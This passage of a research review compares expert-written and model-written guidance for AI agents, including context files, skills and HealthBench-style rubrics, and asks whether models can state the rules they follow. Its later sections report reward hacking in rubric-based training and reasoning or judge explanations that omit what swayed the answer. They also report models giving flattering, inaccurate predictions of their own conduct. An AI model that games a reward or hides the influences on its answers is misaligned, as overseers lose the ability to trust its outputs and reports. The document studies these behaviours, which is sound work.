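| Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with having none. Success rates were about 4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones (the 7% in the paper's introduction is a relative difference). This is modest evidence (p = 0.038), because the researchers made four such comparisons. On 300 tasks from popular projects that had no developers' files, model-written files lowered the average success rate by half a percentage point.

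The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But this meant running more tests and reading more files, and model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23%. Most of these files described how the project was organised, yet agents with such a file found the relevant code no faster than agents without one.

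Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the model-written files mostly repeated documentation that the agents could already read. To test this, they had a model write its file as before, then deleted the rest of the project's documentation. They ran this test with three of the four agents, leaving out Claude Code because of the cost. The model-written files now improved success by an average of 2.7% and beat the developers' files. So the model had summarised the documentation quite well, but the summary was useful only when the agent couldn't read the original. The developers had probably included things that weren't written down anywhere else.

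### Skills that a model has tried out

Nobody tried out the self-written skills in SkillsBench before they were scored. PUFF's first rules would probably have looked poor too without the practice cases. In *Skill^∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its skills by reading records of failed attempts, editing the instructions and trying again. They used a dataset released with an earlier tool for the revisions, then tested the skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than Li and colleagues had used.

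Without revision, the model's self-written skills again led to a slightly lower pass rate than using no skills, 42.9% against 45.5%. After revision, they did better overall than the curated skills, though not in every field.

| Field | Tasks | No skills | Curated skills | Model's revised skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
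| Media | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| All | 83 | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

This is much better evidence for model-written guidance than the SPRI result, because tests decided the outcome and the comparison was with the curated skills themselves. But the model had a chance to correct its instructions after seeing where the agent failed, and the people who wrote the curated skills did not. The soybean pathologists were at a similar disadvantage when AQ11's rules beat their first drafts. The curated skills might have kept their lead if their authors had had the same chance.

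The curated skills were still clearly better in natural science, cybersecurity and finance, and in the last two the revised skills were no better than having no skills. Each field has few tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The curated skills also did better on a group of tasks that the agent never solved without skills but solved at least 40% of the time with curated ones. With the revised skills, it solved these only 29.2% of the time, so trial and error had recovered only part of what the curated skills supplied. On 19 other tasks that the agent could not solve with curated skills or without any, it succeeded 30.5% of the time with the revised skills.

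Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, also found that model-written skills helped much more after revision. Across three sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 without skills, 90 with skills it had just written, and 143 after up to five rounds of revision. The researchers revised and scored each skill on the same task, so these results don't show that a skill would help with a new one. Revision also gave GPT-5.5 more attempts, some of which would have succeeded by luck. To check this, the researchers gave it five more attempts at each of the 87 SkillsBench tasks with its original skills. It solved 48 at least once, compared with 59 after revision, so luck accounts for some of the improvement but not all of it.

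Revision takes a lot of computation. Tao and colleagues' agents read an average of 8.7 million tokens to improve one skill. The method also needs an automatic test for each task, and no such test exists for a reply to a distressed person.

### Why the results differ

A model may be able to write the guidance without an expert if the relevant expertise is already in public text. Li and colleagues suggest this is why curated skills helped least in mathematics and software engineering, which models have read a great deal about. This explanation also fits Tao and colleagues' results by field, but neither group tested it. By deleting the documentation, Gloaguen and colleagues directly tested the narrower idea that guidance is redundant when the agent can read the same facts elsewhere in the project. For emotional support, models have plausibly read most of what the psychologists put in their principles,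 but no experiment has tested that either.

Agents also don't always use public knowledge without guidance. On the flood-risk task, they passed 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% with one. The curated skill named the statistical method the US Geological Survey normally uses and gave the exact functions to apply it. Models have very probably read about this method, but without the skill, the agents tried cruder ones. They may have been like XCON's experts, who knew the exceptions but didn't think of them until something reminded them.

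The best-tested explanation is that guidance helps when it gives the model information it didn't have or wasn't using. Self-written skills contained no such information, and in Tan and colleagues' tests they made almost no difference until the agent learned from its failures. The extra attempts with the original skills serve as a control, separating the effect of better instructions from the effect of trying again. SPRI's results on the first measure fit this explanation, since the score rose appreciably only when the model was given something a psychologist had written. The rise in empathy fits less well. Writing principles may have helped the model use information it already had, or write in a way that GPT-4 rated highly.

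The scoring method could also matter, since GPT-4 judged the emotional support while tests checked the software. *SkillAxe* (2026) scored agents' work on 77 SkillsBench tasks both with the benchmark's own tests and with a model judge that couldn't see those tests. Human-written skills beat unrevised model-written ones under both methods, and one round of revision closed 47 to 67% of the gap. A model judge therefore doesn't always make the two kinds of guidance look equal. But this judge scored work such as spreadsheets and program output, where mistakes are easier to spot than in a sympathetic letter. Nobody has checked whether the apparent parity in SPRI came from using GPT-4 as the judge.

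Extra instructions also raise costs. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the advice about testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16 to 21% without a significant change in its success rate. An earlier study had found that AGENTS.md files made agents more efficient, but according to *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), that study didn't control for how the agents received the text.

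It is less clear whether length also makes agents fail more often. In SkillsBench, the longest skills raised the pass rate by 0.7 points and the shorter ones by about 20, but only five tasks had such long skills, and those may have been harder to help with. Li and colleagues say they still need to compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

The SPRI experiments included a similar comparison, which showed that a short but irrelevant principle can make answers much worse. The researchers gave models principles on unrelated subjects, such as how to greet a client from Saudi Arabia, and had them apply these to the Reddit posts in six steps. GPT-4o-mini's score for following the psychologists' principles fell from 7.9 with no guidance to 2.1. When it applied an irrelevant principle only once, it scored 5.7, so repeated revision made the answers worse.

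## Rubrics written by physicians and by models

The models in those tests read the guidance before they started a task. A judge model uses a rubric to score the finished answer, and developers often train models on the scores. Medicine is a good field for comparing experts' rubrics with models', because physicians have written tens of thousands of criteria for a single test.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released that test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians in 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. TechRound explains that a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or a penalty if it describes something that would mislead the user. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the answer meets, and the final score is between 0 and 1.

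Suppose a user writes that his father has chest pain spreading into one arm, and asks which painkiller to give him. Here is an invented rubric, applied to one answer:

| Criterion: the answer... | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| explains that this may be a heart attack | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| asks about allergies before suggesting aspirin | 5 | No | 0 |
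| uses plain language | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No | 0 |

The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, so 20/25 = 0.8. If the answer had also suggested waiting, it would have lost 8 points and scored 0.48.

HealthBench is large-scale knowledge elicitation without a knowledge engineer. The physicians wrote their criteria in ordinary language, so nobody had to turn them into code. Most criteria also apply to only one conversation, which should make them more reliable than general rules if Compton and Jansen were right about context. But such criteria are hard to reuse. A criterion written for a conversation about chest pain doesn't help with one about a rash, whereas PUFF's 55 rules covered every patient who took its test.

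The cost of the physicians' work does not seem to be public. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, call expert rubrics "painstaking to produce". If each criterion took five minutes, the writing alone would have taken about 4,000 hours. A developer who wanted to train on other questions would need new criteria.

### Two physicians, one criterion

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two people answering at random would disagree in only about 35% of cases if each judged a criterion met 77% of the time, as the physicians did.

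HealthBench's own analysis, apparently using a stricter measure, found that physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of case, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them as often. So the judge model is roughly as good a grader as another physician. But its errors could still be more harmful in training, because the model being trained can learn from a mistake that a single judge makes every time.

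Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer conversations would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

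All these figures are about applying existing criteria. They don't show whether two physicians would write the same criteria, a question that also arose with QMR's disease profiles.

### Asking a model for a rubric

The simplest way to get a rubric from a model is to ask for one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had it write a rubric for each question. It wrote about 155,000 criteria, three times as many as the physicians wrote for HealthBench, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

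One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates 780 milliequivalents from a formula, then recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric restates this answer as a list, with 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and fewer for explaining the caution and showing the arithmetic. An answer that gave good reasons for a different cautious dose would fail an essential criterion.

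The rubric's one pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". When Gunjal and colleagues added up criteria by weight, they gave pitfalls a positive weight, assuming each was phrased as good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. This one describes the mistake, so a judge that applied it literally would have rewarded answers for leaving out the warning.

During training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Training worked best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written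 for each question.

### Checking rubrics against preferences

A model that writes a rubric from the question alone has to guess what separates good answers from bad ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, therefore also show the model a preferred and a rejected answer. The model writes a rubric made up of "hard rules", which are requirements stated in the question, and "principles", which cover qualities such as sound reasoning. It then uses the rubric to judge the same two answers, and the researchers drop the rubric if the model picks the rejected one.

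In one example, the user asks for a description of a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. The judge model with a rubric checked the length limit first and chose the correct answer. Two other judge models chose a longer answer that broke the limit.

The filter is weaker than it looks because, with a single pair of answers, a useless rubric passes half the time by luck, and more often if the judge would have chosen the right answer without it. Many of the preferences also came from models. For the medical questions, other models both wrote and ranked the answers, so those rubrics may involve no physician's judgement.

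Liu and colleagues trained one small model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Across a set of tests, the pair picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, 8.4 points above the best comparable judge. On HealthBench answers they scored 68.3%, compared with 51.8% for the same model without the training. A model trained on the judge's preferences improved much less. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, while training on two rival judges' preferences raised it to 22.5 and 22.7.

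*Auto-Rubric* (2025) replaces the filter with revision. A model proposes a rubric for one pair of answers, tests it, and revises it up to ten times if it picks the wrong answer. This produces a large pool of overlapping criteria. To shrink the pool, an algorithm represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers and repeatedly selects the one that adds the most variety to those already chosen. A reworded duplicate adds almost no variety, so the algorithm skips it. But an odd criterion can add a lot of variety without being important.

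The method used only 70 pairs to produce five themes, such as clarity and factual accuracy, each with practical tips. The themes raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, another test of picking the better answer, from 75.6 to 82.3%. Rubrics written in a single pass raised it to 79.8%, so testing and revision accounted for about a third of the gain. The themes also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 72.0 to 79.0%. But they lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a second test, RM-Bench, from 87.7 to 83.2%.

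### The same training with physicians' criteria

These results show that a model-written rubric is usually better than none. Gunjal and colleagues also compared model-written rubrics with ones written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, varying only how the judge scored the answers, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Scoring method used in training | HealthBench score |
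|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge comparing each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because physicians' criteria also decided the final score. They didn't win, which is good evidence that the best model-written rubrics were about as useful for training, but not that they were better. Elsewhere in the paper, what looks like the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2%, so a gap of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

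The reference answers made more difference than who wrote the rubric. This resembles the soybean experiment, where AQ11 learned from the pathologists' diagnoses instead of their rules. A physician who answers a patient's question shows what matters without having to list it. Rubrics were still useful, since a model trained directly to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%.

### Harder pairs

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap on general questions, including coding, science and safety. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known. They chose many of these because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote short yes-or-no criteria from the question alone, and a senior reviewer merged their criteria. Judge models then chose between the answers under three conditions.

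| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly barely helped, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with only two human-written criteria per question. With the *Auto-Rubric* method, it scored 56.8%, almost exactly what it scored without a rubric.

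The gap is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead judges, including some on which judge models had already reasoned badly. They also checked the human rubrics, but not the models', against sample answers. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. But the judge and the pairs were the same in all three conditions, so the models clearly could apply good criteria that they had failed to write.

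This is consistent with the result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the model that matched the physicians had a reference answer to work from. In *RubricBench*, the model had only the question. Without the reference answer, the model-written rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* also fell behind the physicians', by almost three points.

### Eight answers in order

The most recent comparison, *Rubricon*, uses stronger methods for writing rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a question, and the program keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then adds criteria for parts of the question the rubric doesn't cover, and writes deliberately bad answers to find faults the rubric would miss. Finally, the program removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, and those that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one.

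Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank answers from eight models, then compared each ranking with the one produced by the experts' rubric. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. *Rubricon* scored 0.388 on 1,704 HealthBench conversations and 0.516 on questions in finance and law, higher than every other automatic method they tried. *OpenRubrics* scored 0.119 on HealthBench, but it did not receive the sample answers that *Rubricon* did.

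A correlation of 0.388 is low, but a second physician's rubric wouldn't rank the answers identically either. Without knowing how closely two physicians' rubrics would agree, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the model. Most of the eight answers also came from capable models, and small differences in quality are harder to rank.

The last step in *Rubricon* could discard the criteria that address the strong models' own bad habits. For example, if strong models tend to ramble and weak ones are brief, a criterion that rewards brevity will look misaligned, and the program will remove it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics, which they expect to be much quicker than writing them.

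### What models leave out and make up

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria written by five automatic methods with human criteria. The methods recovered between 26 and 54% of the human criteria, and the best method started from general criteria that people had chosen. Between 54 and 76% of the criteria the methods wrote matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh because a criterion can be sensible without matching a human one. Most human rubrics had four to six items, while three of the methods averaged 13 to 15. A rubric with all five human criteria and ten sensible extras would count as 67% hallucinated.

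The examples are more convincing than the percentages. In one, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from one language to another and wants it "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to state this and say which cases it covered. The model's rubric required complete coverage and particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. In another example, a user asks what 120,000 will be worth after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, whereas the model's rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that used a made-up rate.

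In both cases the model listed what a normal answer would contain and missed the reason not to give that answer. The safety results fit this pattern. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25% of safety pairs using its own rubrics and 91% using human rubrics, which stated when to refuse. Because 25% is well below chance, its own rubrics must have tended to favor the wrong answer.

For medical questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated rubrics capture some of the general intent of HealthBench's criteria but miss the detailed, clinically grounded ones. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions made its own rubrics more like those written by humans. Models also seem weak at writing pitfalls, the criteria that describe likely mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed pitfalls from model-written rubrics, the trained model's score didn't change. They suggest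 that writing useful pitfalls requires somebody to anticipate how a model will fail. XCON's experts had similar trouble anticipating exceptions.

### When the rubric becomes the target

A rubric with gaps can still rank a model's answers reasonably well if the model has never trained on it. During training, however, the model tries many answers and learns whatever earns points, so it will drift towards anything the rubric rewards without a offsetting penalty. If a rubric gives a point for each possible cause of a headache and deducts none for false statements, the safest answer lists every cause the model can think of. Raising a score without doing better at what it was supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

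In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with model-written rubrics, then had three leading models compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The three judges picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but picked the original's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

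On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out.

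Physicians' rubrics are also lopsided, though less so. In HealthBench, 76% of the weight goes to including something and 22.5% to being correct and avoiding faults. Anybody would find it easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern when they used HealthBench's criteria to compare the two models. This weakens the training results above. *Rubrics as Rewards*, *OpenRubrics* and *Rubricon* all use a higher HealthBench score as evidence of better medical answers, but some of those gains may come from answers that include more.

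An inaccurate judge causes a separate problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. For example, it might accept an answer that met half of a two-part requirement, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. By the end, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited, up from 39%. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21%. But the preference for the original model's answers appeared even with the better judge, so a more accurate judge does not fix an incomplete rubric.

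This result is tentative because all the judges were models, no physician compared the answers, and the researchers trained once in each set-up. They say their evidence links the type of criterion to the decline in quality but does not prove causation. Training on criteria also does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026), a separate project from *Auto-Rubric*, trained a model on expert-curated criteria for following instructions, and the model's answers became 33% shorter as its score rose. However, those criteria were for different tasks, and the largest gains were in style and format.

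### Changing the rubric during training

One response is to revise the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the errors of the model being trained to change the criteria and their weights, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. The judge sometimes gave credit for a point even after the researchers deleted the relevant passage from the answer, so their method also checks that the answer contains support for each point.

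*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the rubric varies. To detect reward hacking, the researchers score the same answers with the training judge and a stronger one, and track whether the gap between the two scores grows. Dropping criteria may stop a model from tailoring its answers to a particular list, but it can't penalise an error that no criterion covers.

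Revising the rubric during training can add the missing criterion, much as a pathologist's correction added a missing rule in ripple-down rules. But a training run produces far too many answers for physicians to read, so a model has to find most of the mistakes. If that model has also learned a false claim about a drug, it won't add a criterion against the claim, however often the rubric is revised.

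## Whether a model can state the rules it follows

A model that has learned a skill from examples may be no better at stating the rules it follows than Ben-David and Mandel's students were at writing down their grading rules. Developers who ask a model for its principles may not notice when it gets them wrong, because the answer will be fluent whether or not it is accurate.

### What people can report

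*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also reported causes that had no effect. In another experiment, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it thought it had increased it. Students who read the scene without the passage predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about causes, so an explanation is accurate only if the true cause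 is noticeable and happens to be plausible.

They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they conceded that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that accuracy depends on what the question asks for. People can report information they were attending to, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem. They have to infer an answer if they never attended to the information, and the shoppers had probably never attended to position.

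This is a problem for anyone who interviews experts because, as Ericsson and Simon also point out, thinking becomes automatic with repetition and leaves fewer steps to report. Clancey's physicians, who struggled to justify rules they used every day, fit this description. Asking for explanations can also change the thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but describing or explaining one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

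People do much better when the question lists the possible causes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes that differed on nine attributes, then rate how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44. For films, the correlation was 0.57. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person did, so people weren't just working out their weights from their choices.

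About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. The list of attributes probably helped more. A shopper asked to rate the importance of only fabric, stitching and colour could not have reported the effect of position, however well they understood their own choice.

### Comparing stated and actual weights

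The same test works on models. Researchers set or measure the rule a model uses, ask the model to state its rule, and compare its answer with the rule they set or measured. To measure a rule, they give the model many choices and find the weights that best predict what it picks.

Here is an invented example of a judge model that compares answers on three factors, with weights from −100 to 100:

| Factor | Weight in its choices | Report A | Report B |
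|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Length | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Politeness | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Correlation with its choices | | 0.97 | −0.11 |

The correlation for report B uses each column's deviations from its average, which is 50 in every case. The deviations are 0, 50 and −50 for the actual weights, and 50, −30 and −20 for report B. Multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 0 − 1,500 + 1,000 = −500. Dividing this by the square roots of both columns' sums of squares (70.7 and 61.6) gives −0.11.

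Suppose the judge compares two equally polite answers. The first scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.8. With the actual weights, the first gets 45 + 20 = 65 points and the second gets 30 + 80 = 110, so the judge picks the second. Anyone who believed report B would expect 94 points for the first and 76 for the second, and would predict that the judge picks the first.

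A high correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights it uses can still mislead. Three weights may match by luck, so researchers need to test many more. A model could also guess correctly that it values accuracy, because most people do. The best experiments therefore train a model to use randomly chosen weights, which it can't guess from common sense.

### Learning a rule before being able to report it

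In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights on five attributes of one kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose washing machines by noise, price and three other attributes. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, using a separate conversation so that it could not look back at its choices.

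Partway through training, the model had a skill that it mostly couldn't describe. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned the choices about as well without learning to report their weights, and two of them ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. A model's skill at a task is therefore poor evidence that it can explain how it does the task.

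A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues also found that the learned preferences had moved to earlier layers by the later stage of training. They suspect this made the preferences available to the parts of the network that put things into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave markedly better reports when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

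The 0.83 is a favourable result because the researchers chose the training settings partly by how accurate the reports were. Most expertise is also much more complex than adding up five weighted factors. For example, a physician who considers a patient's age only when choosing an antibiotic isn't using one fixed weight for age.

The design came from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which used two OpenAI models. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights reflected in the trained models' choices.

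| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model after it learned the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense doesn't explain the later reports. In the practice, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. Practice also helped with new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is encouraging for developers who want principles from a model, but they would need to know some of the rules already to train it.

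In earlier work on broader tendencies, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of behaviour such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on risky choices and, when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this ability to report learned behaviour as unreliable unless researchers train it. A one-word label also falls short of a usable principle, which would have to specify how much risk the model accepts and for what reward.

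These results don't prove that the models observe their own workings. Training on risky choices might separately teach a model to call itself risk-seeking. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against guessing, but note that the models' reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. A developer who only wants an accurate list of weights doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The question matters more when nobody can check the list, because the developer then has to trust the process that produced it.

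### Behaviour nobody planted

Models do much worse at describing their ordinary behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine existing tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. It measured how often nine models did these things in different situations and asked each model to predict its own rates. It tested three of the models both with and without extra reasoning.

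| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

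Asking a model about itself therefore produced no better predictions than asking it about AI in general. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge. Naming the model as the subject did make the predictions more flattering. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain themselves with theories anybody could have supplied.

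Some training can help models describe their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so a model was partly describing how it had behaved before training.

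These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, who tested a few named weights that a model had just learned from thousands of examples. Ordinary behaviour in a long task depends on many things that nobody has listed, and generated principles usually have to describe something closer to that kind of behaviour.

A model may state a simple rule and then break it. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) showed models partly coloured line drawings of objects in *When to Call an Apple Red*. They asked each model how much of an object must be red for it to count as red, and what colour the object was. In one case, GPT-5 mini gave a threshold of 50% and described the apple as "predominantly white", but still answered "red". The model broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a familiar colour.

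The 173 people who did the same task were not obviously better. Those asked for a threshold at the start gave 60% on average but began calling objects coloured at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, so people may have been applying their rule to the area they thought was coloured. That explanation doesn't fit the models, which estimated the coloured area accurately and apparently went by what colour apples usually are.

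### Influences missing from the reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, much as people think aloud, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models.

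Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, but it is often all a user reads. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

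Judge models also fail to mention things that affect their choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six judge models choose between two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned dates in its reasons. On creative writing, the labels had a 71-point effect on Claude 3 Haiku's choices, and it never mentioned dates either. A date could be relevant to a factual answer, since scientific knowledge changes, but a judge that used the date for that reason should have said so.

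A developer therefore can't rely on a judge's explanation to tell whether the judge followed its rubric. Asking a second model may not help either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to agree with that model's description of itself, but people's ratings of the same behaviour did not.

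### Faithful principles and good principles

A principle is faithful if it describes how the model actually decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which can persuade people while leaving out what influenced the model. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the principle is good advice. If a judge model usually picks the longer answer but states the principle "choose the more accurate answer", it has given good advice that doesn't describe how it decides. The faithful principle would be "choose the longer answer", which is bad advice.

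Which of these a developer needs depends on what the principle is for:

| Use of the principle | Does it have to be faithful? | Does it have to be good advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training or instructing another model | No | Yes |
| Scoring answers with a judge model | The judge has to follow it once it has it | Yes |
| Predicting or auditing the model's behaviour | Yes | No |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected | Yes | No |
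| Finding out what a model learned from experts | Yes | Only if somebody will act on it |

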